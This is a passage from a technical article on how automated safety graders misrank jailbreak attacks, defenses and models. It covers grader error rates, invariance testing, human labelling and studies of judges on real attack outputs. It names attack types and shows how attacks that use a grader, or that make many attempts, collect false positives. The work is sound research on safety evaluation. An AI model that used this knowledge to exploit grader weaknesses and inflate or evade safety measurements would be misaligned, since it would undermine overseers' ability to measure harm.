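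Let a and b be the true rates of systems A and B, and let TPR and FPR be the grader's true and false positive rates on each. Applying the formula for the expected attack success rate to each system and subtracting B's from A's gives

expected gap = (TPR_A − FPR_A)(a − b) + (TPR_A − TPR_B)b + (FPR_A − FPR_B)(1 − b)

The first term is the true gap, shrunk by the grader's errors. If the grader's error rates are the same for both systems, only this term remains, and the measured order matches the true order as long as TPR exceeds FPR. The second term appears when the grader catches a larger share of the harm from one system, and the third when it has a higher false-alarm rate on one system.

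False alarms dominate when harm is rare, because almost all the responses are harmless. If b is 3%, a one-point difference in false positive rates moves the gap by 0.97 points, while a one-point difference in true positive rates moves it by only 0.03. Suppose that a grader catches 90% of the harm from both systems but raises more false alarms on B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 6% | 3% |
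| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 6% |
| Expected attack success rate | 7.3% | 8.5% |

A is harmful twice as often as B, but B looks worse. The true difference in harm adds 2.6 points to A's measured rate relative to B's, but the grader's extra false alarms on B add 3.9 points to B's. The grader is right about 98% of A's responses and 94% of B's, so its accuracy wouldn't worry most evaluators.

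The order reverses once the false positive rate on B exceeds about 4.7%. Miss rates alone would have to differ far more to reverse it. If the false positive rate were 2% on both systems and the grader caught 90% of B's harmful responses, it would have to miss more than half of A's. When most responses are harmful, as with a strong attack on a weakly defended model, uneven miss rates matter more than uneven false positive rates.

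Collecting more responses makes the wrong ranking more likely. The evaluator in this example would rank B above A about 77% of the time with 500 requests per system, and more than 99% of the time with 10,000. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes the same point about tests of product changes, where adding tasks only makes a biased estimate more precise.

Equal accuracy on both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right about 80% of each system's responses, but the expected attack success rates are 46% and 60%. They differ because most of the grader's errors are misses on the first system and false alarms on the second. The figures imply that the grader catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared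 with 90% and 30% for the second.

What matters is therefore the balance between the two kinds of error. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, expresses this as a signed error for each system, equal to the false alarms minus the misses, as a share of all responses. Then

observed gap = true gap + (signed error on A − signed error on B)

In the table above, the signed errors are 1.3 points on A and 5.5 on B, which turns a true gap of 3.0 points into an observed gap of −1.2. This form is useful because the evaluator already knows the observed gap. If A has the higher observed rate, the order is right as long as A's signed error minus B's is smaller than A's observed lead.

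### Levels of invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give a questionnaire to groups that might read the questions differently. They call a test invariant if people with the same level of the trait have the same chance of each score, whatever their group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, take this definition from Meredith (1993) and illustrate it with a linear model:

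score = intercept + slope × trait + noise

For a grader, the trait is whether the response is harmful, coded 1 or 0, and the score is whether the grader flags it. The intercept is the false positive rate, and the slope is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Vandenberg and Lance (2000) reviewed the ways of testing invariance and recommended a sequence of increasingly demanding checks. Its main steps translate as follows:

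| Level | Meaning for a grader | What an evaluator can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure | The verdicts respond to harmfulness on every system, and not, for example, to harmfulness on one and writing style on another | No rates yet |
| Same slopes | A rise of 10 points in the true rate raises every system's expected rate by the same amount | Changes within each system, such as the effects of a defense on two models, if the defense does not alter the error rates |
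| Same intercepts as well | Both error rates are the same on every system | The systems' rates |

Comparing systems requires the third level, which statisticians call scalar or strong invariance. The example from Chouldechova and colleagues reaches only the second. The slope is 0.6 for both systems, but the intercepts are 16% and 30%, which accounts for the whole difference between the observed rates. Equal slopes and intercepts guarantee the right order on average, but the order can also be right without them if the true gap is large enough.

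Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume invariance between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. They discuss benchmarks used to measure traits such as intelligence, but differences in training also affect how models write, refuse and hedge, and a grader may be more accurate on some of those styles than on others.

A grader can also violate invariance without favouring either system. Suppose it catches 95% of blatant harm and 60% of borderline harm, whichever system wrote the response. If 80% of A's harmful responses are blatant but only 20% of B's are, the true positive rate is 88% on A and 67% on B. Hiding the systems' names from the grader would not change this. Blinding is still worthwhile, but the evaluator also has to measure the grader's error rates on each system's own responses.

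Two graders can differ in strictness and still each rank the systems correctly on average, provided each treats all the systems alike. A test for differences in strictness between graders is therefore little help to someone who wants a ranking from a single grader. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports such a test of five graders, run separately for each of five models on two benchmarks. The graders differed in average strictness in all ten cases (p < 0.001). Because each test used only one model's responses, none could show whether a grader was stricter on one model than on another.

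### Label responses from every system

The most direct check is to have people label a sample of each system's responses, then count the grader's errors for each system. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each system and attack, which they say jailbreak studies rarely do.

The sample should include unflagged responses as well as flagged ones, since reviewing only the flags leaves the misses uncounted. If each system in the example above gave 2,000 responses, an evaluator might label 100 flagged and 300 unflagged responses from each, drawn at random. The typical results would be:

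| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses | 146 | 170 |
| Harmful among the 100 labelled | 74 | 32 |
| Unflagged responses | 1,854 | 1,830 |
| Harmful among the 300 labelled | 2 | 1 |

The evaluator has to weight these results because flagged responses are heavily overrepresented in the sample. The grader flagged 8.5% of B's responses, and 68% of those flags are false, so false alarms make up about 5.8% of B's responses. Subtracting the misses, which are about 0.3%, leaves a signed error of 5.5 points. The same calculation gives 1.3 points for A. The difference is 4.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.7, so the extra false alarms on B more than explain its observed lead of 1.2 points.

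Drawing 400 responses from each system regardless of the flags would give a standard error of about 1.4 points. Matching the first design's precision would take about four times as many labels, because most would go to responses the grader had correctly passed.

Random selection within each group matters because evaluators often prefer to check difficult cases. Crayton compared two samples from one study, in which an automatic scorer flagged model responses for making unsupported claims about things that do not exist. For one type of prompt, 67% of the flags were correct in a sample chosen to include difficult cases, compared with 96% in a sample balanced across models and prompts. The first sample helps find the scorer's weaknesses but gives the wrong error rate for the study.

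The annotators should not know which system wrote a response or how the grader scored it. Their errors can still differ between systems. If B hides harmful instructions in technical language that neither the grader nor the annotators understand, the annotators will not catch the grader's misses. Responses on difficult subjects therefore need labels from experts.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a comparison in which uneven judge errors reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers, and two judges marked each response as correct or not. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

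Fiedler measures the judge's quality on each model with Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is the slope in the terms above. J was 0.09 on Gemma 3 and 0.38 on Qwen for one judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 for the other. These differences were large enough to be a clear warning before anyone compared the models. The second judge was a Gemma model, so the reversal was not simply due to a judge favouring its own family.

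A difference in J between systems is a warning sign, but finding no difference is only weak evidence that the grader treats them alike. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, J is 0.6 for both systems, yet the observed rates differ by 14 points. Evaluators should compare both error rates, or the signed errors, as well as J.

### When the test finds no difference

With few labels, a test for equal error rates is likely to give a p-value above 0.05 even when the grader's error rates differ greatly between systems. Researchers often treat the grader as fair after getting such a result. Suppose an evaluator labels 50 harmless responses from each system in the first example, where the false positive rates are 2% for A and 6% for B. The expected counts are one false positive for A and three for B, and Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.62. Detecting the difference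 80% of the time would take about 370 harmless responses from each system.

Crayton's balanced sample is a real example of the problem. It contained 48 responses for each of six prompt conditions, which take the place of systems here. The scorer's overall F1, a common summary of misses and false alarms, was high at 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) in one condition to 33.3% (7 of 21) in another. A test of whether all six rates were equal gave p = 0.105, so the data are compatible with equal rates but also with differences large enough to ruin a comparison. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between rates of around 20% to 30% would take 292 negative responses per condition.

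Fiedler's results for mathematics show that passing such a test is not enough. The two models were practically tied, with a true gap of 0.3 points, and the confidence intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. But the judges scored Gemma 3 lower by 4.6 and 3.8 points, and the confidence intervals for these gaps excluded zero, so an evaluator who relied on the test would have wrongly reported a clear difference between the models.

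A better approach is to check whether the labels rule out a difference large enough to matter. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute guide to assessing automated graders, describes one version of this. The researcher chooses a range of differences too small to matter and concludes that two graders are equivalent only if the whole uncertainty interval lies inside it. The guide mentions a common default of −0.18 to 0.18 in log-odds. For a comparison of systems, however, the acceptable range depends on the gap between them. A change of 0.18 would raise a false positive rate of 6% to 7.1%. That is harmless if the systems' true rates are 20 points apart, but it could reverse a gap of one point.

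To support a ranking, the difference between the grader's signed errors on the compared systems must be smaller than the observed gap. In a second check in Crayton's study, another language model labelled responses to several follow-up prompts for the same 300 combinations of model and question, so the comparison used matched cases. A prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge seemed to produce 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. The grader's signed errors on the two prompts differed by 7.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Since that interval extends beyond 9.3, grading error could explain the whole gap.

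A more forceful prompt, which also insisted that the invented thing existed, had an observed gap of 11.3 points. The signed errors differed by 4.3 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 8.5, so the scorer overstated the gap but did not reverse the order. Both conclusions depend on the reference labels, which came from a language model. A second model's labels gave similar gaps, but two language models can make the same mistake.

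### Add a grader-by-system term

When several graders have scored the same responses, a regression can test whether their differences change from system to system. A logistic model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag:

log-odds of a flag = baseline + grader + system + grader × system

The last term is the grader-by-system interaction, measured here in log-odds. Dubois and colleagues recommend this term for checking whether automated graders favour their own output. They use Bayesian models, which give a range of plausible values for each effect, and extend them to severity scores and repeated questions. They demonstrate the method on simulated data, so users still have to measure how biased their own graders are.

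In the first example, an error-free human would flag 6% of A's responses and 3% of B's, while the grader flags 7.3% and 8.5%. The grader's odds of flagging a response are 1.2 times the human's for A and 3.0 times for B, and the interaction term measures this difference.

The interaction term can also be large when the grader preserves the ranking. In the earlier example, false alarms turned true rates of 20% on A and 10% on B into 28% and 19%. The grader's error rates are the same on both systems, but it multiplies the odds of a flag by 1.6 on A and 2.1 on B. With enough data, a test would find a significant interaction, because in this model, treating the systems alike means changing their log-odds by the same amount.

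If there is a trusted human label for each response, a different regression avoids this problem:

log-odds of a flag = baseline + harmful + system + harmful × system

Here "harmful" is the human label and the flag is the grader's verdict. The system term compares the two systems' false positive rates, and the interaction measures whether the difference between systems changes for harmful responses. If both terms are zero, the grader has the same error rates on the two systems. Both need narrow intervals to support that conclusion, and the interaction will be particularly uncertain if few responses are harmful.

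In some evaluations, the judge picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each one. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) models this design by giving each judge an affinity for each system. The chance that system A beats system B depends on the systems' abilities, the order of presentation and the judge's affinity for A minus its affinity for B. Like the first regression, this model can separate a judge's preference for a system from the system's ability only when other judges do not share that preference. Neither model can reveal a preference that all the automated judges share unless humans also judge at least some of the responses.

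### Many-facet Rasch models

Exam boards use a related method when examiners mark different answers with different rubrics. A many-facet Rasch model places the work, the rubric questions and the raters on one scale. In the version that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply to hate speech,

log-odds of choosing a rating over the one below it = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for that rating

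A question is difficult if few comments get a high rating on it. The word "severity" can mislead here, because a severe rater needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful and so flags fewer comments.

The basic many-facet Rasch model adjusts for each rater's overall strictness but assumes that a rater is equally strict with everything. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this may be unrealistic when raters treat some subjects differently. Adjusting for the grader with the basic model would therefore leave a grader-by-system interaction in the scores. Most such models also assume that strictness does not depend on the order in which raters see the work. If a rater scores all of A's responses before B's and gradually becomes more lenient, the drift will look like a difference between the systems. Mixing the two systems' responses in the scoring order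 prevents this.

Researchers test for uneven treatment by adding a term for each combination of rater and group, a method known as differential rater functioning. Sachdeva and Boudol used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models rated 5,990 of the comments. The researchers fixed each comment's hatefulness at the value estimated from human ratings, so any remaining difference reflected how the language models rated it.

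In a separate set of 70 heavily annotated comments, all nine models flagged more readily than the median human. This could leave a ranking of comments intact, but the models also treated comments differently depending on whom they targeted, which is a more serious problem. Of the 126 combinations of nine models and 14 target groups, 82 had terms that were significant at the 10% level or stricter, when chance would produce only about 13. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than expected, while most did so less readily for comments about gay people.

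These results don't show how often the order of comments changed. With thousands of comments, even small differences are statistically significant. The researchers also built a separate scale from the language models' ratings alone, and its order of comments had a Spearman correlation of 0.916 with the human one. That doesn't prove the uneven treatment is harmless, because a modest shift in all the comments about one group could change how that group compares with another while leaving the overall correlation high. The size of each term relative to the gap of interest is more informative than the number of significant terms or the correlation.

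A safety evaluator could apply the same method, replacing comments with responses and target groups with systems. Sachdeva and Boudol did not test this, and they collected only one rating per comment from each model. The method would also need a human-based scale, because without one the terms show only how each grader departs from the others.

Reversing the order of the ten questions in the prompt significantly lowered the odds of choosing a higher rating for four of the nine models, by 24% to 46%. An effect that is the same for every system leaves the ranking intact, but only if the evaluator uses the same question order throughout.

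An evaluator who has tested one version of a grader should not assume that the next version has the same error rates on each system. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used a many-facet Rasch model on essay scores and found that strictness shifted in all five comparisons between versions of a judge, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000.

### Reword the rubric without changing its meaning

The remaining test needs no human labels on the responses. The evaluator rewords the grading instructions without changing their meaning, grades the same responses again and counts the verdicts that change.

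Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, applied this to judges that decide whether an AI agent's actions broke a safety policy. They took 500 records of agents at work from two benchmarks and used a language model to rewrite the policy. Some versions changed the sentence structure, some replaced words with synonyms, and others moved the exceptions into a separate section at the start. Three people checked that the rewrites kept the same scope, exceptions, burden of proof and other features. The team also ran the original policy three times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance. Subtracting this baseline gives the excess flips:

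| Judge | Flips on identical reruns | Excess flips from rewording | Flips from a strict to a lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |

The excess was statistically significant for every judge except GPT-5.4-mini, which had looked unstable mainly because of its high baseline. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect of the three kinds of rewrite on every judge except Gemini, and it produced an excess of 9.1% for DeepSeek. The detailed results also include an excess of 10.4% for Gemini when only the sentence structure changed, although the summary gives 9.1% as the maximum.

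The last column comes from a second test, in which the team made the policy more lenient. A judge that ignored the policy would pass the rewording test but fail this one. All four judges shifted in the expected direction, and only one of nearly 400 changed verdicts went the other way.

In Weng and colleagues' results, the deliberate, real change flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, many times more than the cosmetic rewording did. These figures do not support their conclusion that judges react to both kinds of change with comparable strength and cannot tell them apart. The results do show that wording adds some error, including on cases where the human labels were clear.

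The study also reports that 18% to 43% of the flips it observed were "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite. Because this is a share of flips, not of verdicts, it can be high even for a judge that is insensitive to wording. For example, GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model tested separately, had no excess flips, but 31% of its flips counted as unreasonable. It changed its verdicts about as often when the policy stayed the same, so that percentage is not evidence that the wording affected it.

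For a ranking, the main limitation is that the study reports overall flip rates without breaking them down by the system that produced each record. If a new wording adds flags to 5% of A's responses and 5% of B's, the gap between the systems stays the same. If it instead removes flags from 5% of B's, the overall flip rate is identical but the gap moves by 10 points. An evaluator should therefore calculate the flags added minus the flags removed for each system and compare the results. The study's correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 between safety scores under the original and rewritten policies describe the order of individual cases, not of systems.

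*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed version of the rewording test for graded scores. The test introduces typing errors, line breaks and synonyms into the prompt, then fits a model in which each wording has its own slope and thresholds between scores, but all wordings share one estimate of each response's quality. If the slopes or thresholds differ, the wording has changed how the judge uses the scale.

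Like the variance split, that shared estimate counts a bias towards one system as real quality if the bias persists under every wording. A judge can therefore pass any rewording test and still rank two systems in the wrong order.

Results may not carry over to another rubric either. When Weng and colleagues repeated their test with a different safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from having the fewest excess flips of the four judges to having the most. Evaluators therefore have to run the test on the same rubric they will use to rank the systems.

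## Comparing attacks and defenses

Comparing attacks or defenses is harder for a grader than most comparisons, because both change how the model writes. An attack may lead the model to answer as a story, in code or in a language it handles badly. A defense may lead it to apologise, hedge or produce broken text. Validating a grader on ordinary refusals and ordinary harmful answers reveals little about its errors on such responses. If those errors differ between two attacks, the observed order is correct only if the difference in signed errors is below the observed gap.

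Many attacks also use a grader. Some generate many responses and keep the one with the highest harm score, and others use the score to decide what to try next. Both methods favour responses that the grader overrates, even if the attack's designers didn't intend this.

### Judges tested on the output of attacks

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) compared graders' verdicts with human labels on responses from real attacks. They ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench. One attack sampled responses to the plain request. Two added an optimised string of characters, and one of these used a grader's feedback to guide the optimisation. The fourth tried many randomly altered versions of the request, and the fifth had another model rephrase it.

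The team first ran StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, and kept only responses that scored above 0.5, because labelling every response would have cost too much. People then labelled the remaining responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a label of 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged whether the model was complying, not whether the instructions it gave would work.

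The published counts contain errors. The authors labelled 2,370 responses and outside annotators labelled 4,272, for a total of 6,642, but one passage gives 6,442. The paper also swaps two percentages, reporting 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The harmful share can't be 78%, because the paper says that the number of responses falls with each grade from 1 to 5, which limits the three harmful grades to at most 60%. So people confirmed only about 22% of the StrongREJECT flags they checked.

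The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis Guard and JailJudge. Half of the responses for each pairing of attack and model were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one passage and 53% in another.

The judges' accuracy depended on the pairing of model and attack. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. An average pairing has only about 137 responses, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 4 points, so the exact figures for single pairings mean little. But no judge did well overall, and changing the score at which a response is flagged would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one in 48% to 64%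 of pairs, depending on the attack, compared with 50% by chance.

A panel of judges would not have solved the problem, because the judges made many of the same mistakes. On responses that the other three judges got wrong, one judge was right only 17% of the time. For several of the 100 requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

These errors can change a ranking of attacks. On Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model, the attack that samples altered requests had the highest reported success rate of the five. It fell to last place when the team multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack, the share of the judge's flags that human labels confirmed.

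The corrected order is also uncertain. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. It also assumes that each success rests on one flagged response, but this attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and can collect several flags. If each flag independently had a 22% chance of being right, a request with five flags would have a 71% chance of including a real success. The correction shows that the attack's lead was unreliable, but not that the attack is the weakest of the five.

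### Responses that nobody labelled

People labelled only the flagged responses, so the number of harmful responses StrongREJECT missed is unknown. If it missed more from some attacks than from others, even the corrected rates could rank the attacks in the wrong order.

The near-chance accuracy was also measured on unusually hard responses. Most attempted attacks end in a plain refusal, which any reasonable judge recognises, and the screening removed nearly all of these. If 10% of an evaluation's responses were as hard as the ones in this study, a judge that graded 55% of those and 99% of the rest correctly would be 94.6% accurate overall.

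This may explain why other work reports much better results than the study does. In his comparison of six graders, Mu found that StrongREJECT and HarmBench agreed strongly with people on the two human-labelled datasets, although JADES did better. The coin flip in the study's title therefore doesn't fairly describe how safety judges perform in general. But a judge with high overall accuracy can still be unreliable on the cases that decide which attack ranks first, because nearly all of an attack success rate comes from flagged responses rather than easy refusals.

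Choosing requests that are easier to judge helps somewhat. Schwinn and colleagues kept the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%. They used the same labels to select the requests and to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new responses would probably be lower. A benchmark of easily judged requests would also provide little information about attacks that produce ambiguous answers.

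### False positives accumulate over attempts

Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of several responses to a request. If the grader wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, independently each time, the chance of at least one false flag in K attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use this formula to show that a grader with a false positive rate of 1% would report success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts, even if the model never complied. The figure rises to 63% after 100 attempts:

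| False positive rate per response | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 63% |

A difference in the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks even when the grader has the same error rates on every response. Suppose one attack makes a single attempt per request and actually succeeds on 40% of requests, while another makes 100 attempts per request and never succeeds. With a grader that detects every harmful response but has a 1% false positive rate, the measured success rates would be about 41% for the first attack and 63% for the second.

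False positives accumulate more slowly if they cluster on certain requests. For example, a grader that always misreads responses to the same 1% of requests, and no others, would wrongly flag 1% of requests however many attempts the attack made. So if a grader's false positive rate averages 1% but varies between requests, it would wrongly flag at most 63% of requests after 100 attempts. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If errors are independent, requiring three flags to count a request would reduce the 63% to about 8%, but it would also exclude requests where the model complied only once or twice in 100 attempts.

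Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. With a single attempt per request, all three of their graders had given a success rate of 0%. With 100 attempts, matching refusal phrases gave 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and the language model Qwen3, using StrongREJECT's written criteria, gave 50%. In an informal manual check, one author found real successes on about 42% of the requests. Repetition therefore produced some real successes, but more than half of the successes counted by phrase matching were probably false.

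Even requiring two strict graders to agree may not be strict enough when there are many attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) generated 30,000 responses to each of 400 requests with a small Qwen model. Its first judge flagged 4.4% of the 12 million responses, the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%, and both flagged 0.12%. Yet 377 of the 400 requests, or 94%, had at least one response that both judges flagged. A joint false positive rate of 0.01% would produce a similar figure even with no real successes.

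A useful control is to give plain requests as many attempts as the attack gets. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, did this for 19 attacks on six models. The average success rate of plain requests rose from 23% with five attempts to 37% with 80. Subtracting this baseline from the attack's success rate removes the real successes and false alarms that come from repetition alone. However, it removes the right number of false alarms only if the grader misgrades responses to plain requests as often as it misgrades responses to the attack.

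### Attack rankings under different graders

Nguyen and colleagues also ran eight attacks on three models, with 50 requests each, and applied the same three graders. Averaged over the models, the attack success rates were:

| Kind of attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Refinement by another model | 91% | 46% | 21% |
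| Rewriting | 88% | 15% | 23% |
| Fictional scenario | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Optimised string | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| Genetic search | 63% | 7% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Examples in the prompt | 14% | 1% | 15% |

The order of the attacks depends heavily on the grader. Translation ranks first with two graders and last with the third, and phrase matching and Qwen3 put 20 of the 28 pairs of attacks in opposite orders. Responses from one model, Vicuna, explain much of the disagreement about translation. In 31 of the 50 responses selected for review, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so phrase matching counts it as a success.

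The classifier gives far higher rates than Qwen3 for translation and far lower rates for fictional scenarios, so differences in overall strictness cannot explain the table. Some of the disagreement may come from how the study chose responses. When an attack produced several responses, phrase matching needed only one of them to pass, while the classifier scored a single response picked by a separate model. Qwen3 also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first under its own grading, and nobody validated Qwen3's grades against human labels.

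The same data give a stable order of models. With every grader, the success rate averaged over the eight attacks is highest against Vicuna, second highest against Qwen3-8B and lowest against Llama 2. The graders differ much more on the attacks than on the models.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found a similar contrast for attacks that unfold over a conversation. They ran five such attacks on four models, using 159 HarmBench requests. Each attack came with a judge that decided when it had succeeded. The team compared the rates from these judges with the rates when three judges all had to agree. The averages over the four models are:

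| Kind of attack | Attack's own judge | All three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Planned chain of questions | 89% | 39% |
| Escalation in small steps | 86% | 20% |
| Planning by several models | 78% | 62% |
| Gradual steering | 58% | 50% |
| Indirect framing | 53% | 34% |

The rates could only fall or stay the same, because each attack's own judge was one of the three. The order did not have to change, but half of the ten pairs of attacks reversed. On Llama-3-8B, the attack that escalates in small steps went from first to last.

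The last three attacks in the table all used the same judge, and they rank in the same order in both columns for all four models. Every reversal is between attacks that used different judges. The first column therefore has the confounded design in which each system has its own grader, which accounts for much of the change between columns.

There is also some evidence that a judge can report inflated success rates for the attack it was designed for. Two of the judges generally reported similar rates, but for an attack that escalates in small steps, one reported less than half the rate that the attack's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges designed for a particular attack may overfit to it. An attack that runs until its own judge reports success will also tend to stop on that judge's false positives.

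No people labelled these responses, so the agreement between the three judges has not been checked against human judgement. Even under a common grading standard, the ranking of attacks depended on the interaction limit. With up to 50 interactions per request, planning by several models was the strongest attack on all four models. With a limit of ten, gradual steering was strongest on three of them. Every attack succeeded least often against GPT-5 under both limits, so the claim that GPT-5 was the most resistant of the four models is much safer than any claim about the best attack.

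Some studies show that measured success rates change with the grader, but not whether rankings change too. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines Garak, an open-source program that sends a model many kinds of attack and reports a success rate for each. Most of Garak's built-in graders use fixed rules, such as searching for certain phrases. The researchers collected about 23,000 responses from three models and regraded them with the language model Grok-4.1. Grok's verdicts differed from Garak's on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, on more than half in six of them, and on 97% in the worst.

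A third grader, GPT-5.2, served as the reference. The built-in graders matched its verdicts 72% of the time in those 22 categories and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time, although the built-in graders did better in four categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses. Erez and colleagues estimate that reported success rates could be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, an upper bound that assumes all of a grader's errors in a category go the same way.

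The study does not test whether the order of the attacks or of the models changed. The order of the attacks seems likely to have changed, since the accuracy of the built-in graders ranged from 2% to 100% depending on the category. Ranking the categories by Garak's default rates also means comparing figures from different graders. Comparing models within one category is safer. Erez and colleagues conclude that grading error depends mainly on the kind of attack, because their uncertainty intervals had similar widths for all three models. But they define those widths by an agreement rate for each attack, which may explain some of the similarity.

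### Tone and format

Defenses can change the style of a response without making it any safer. Two studies from March 2025 measured how much this alone can affect a verdict. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People labelled the new versions and agreed with the original labels on at least 99% of them. The researchers report the error rates of four safety classifiers, from which the share of responses that each one flagged follows:

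| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 55% | 51% | 48% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 30% | 31% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 55% | 54% | 54% | 47% |

About half of the responses in every column are harmful. A defense that only made the model answer in stories would appear to reduce harm by 16 points with the HarmBench classifier and increase it by 4 points with Llama Guard. With only 100 responses, the smaller changes may be noise. The HarmBench drop is harder to dismiss as noise because the classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful stories, compared with 6 of the harmful originals.

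Overall accuracy was a poor predictor of such weaknesses. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four on the original responses, but it missed every harmful response when the researchers surrounded the harmful text with harmless text. The same change did not increase the number of harmful responses that HarmBench missed.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) studied judges that pick the safer of two responses. When the two were identical except that one began with an apology, the right answer was always a tie, but most of the 11 judges chose the apologetic version more often. GPT-4 Turbo chose it by a net margin of 97 points. One judge, Command R, chose the version without the apology more often, by a net margin of 49 points.

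The effect was much smaller in a realistic comparison. When the researchers added apologies to all of one model's responses and compared them with another model's, the win rate shifted by at most 15 points. Real differences between the responses evidently outweighed the apology in most cases. A shift that large could still reverse the order of two systems with similar win rates, and a defense that makes a model apologise before complying would benefit from this effect. Combining several judges reduced the effect but did not remove it.

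*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found similar problems in responses from actual attacks. It scored the same stored responses with WildGuard and with a language model that judged whether the response fulfilled the request. WildGuard inflated apparent success by 41 to 68% on attacks that hide a request in code or an encoding. Such a classifier reads the request along with the response and can flag harmful intent even if the model provided nothing useful. Because this error is specific to certain kinds of attack, it can raise their rank.

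Tone still affects language-model judges, at least small ones. In a separate experiment on general answer quality, Nguyen and colleagues had models rate original answers and versions that another team had rewritten in a fearful tone while trying to preserve the information. The average rating out of 10 fell by 0.4 points with Llama 2 as the judge and by almost 2 points with Qwen3-8B. This difference between the judges resembles the pattern in the safety studies, although the task was not safety grading.

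### Rankings of defenses

No published study seems to have ranked several defenses with one grader and then checked whether the order holds with another. The closest is probably *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine defenses on 49 models and had several judges score the outputs. Disagreement between judges added considerable variance to the safety results. That finding concerns the verdicts and rates, and does not establish whether the defenses would stay in the same order under a different judge.

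Luo and Han compared 15 defenses and many combinations of them, using the HarmBench classifier to decide whether an attack had succeeded. In an appendix, they checked judges against human labels both with and without defenses, which is the right kind of test, but the ranking depends on one judge.

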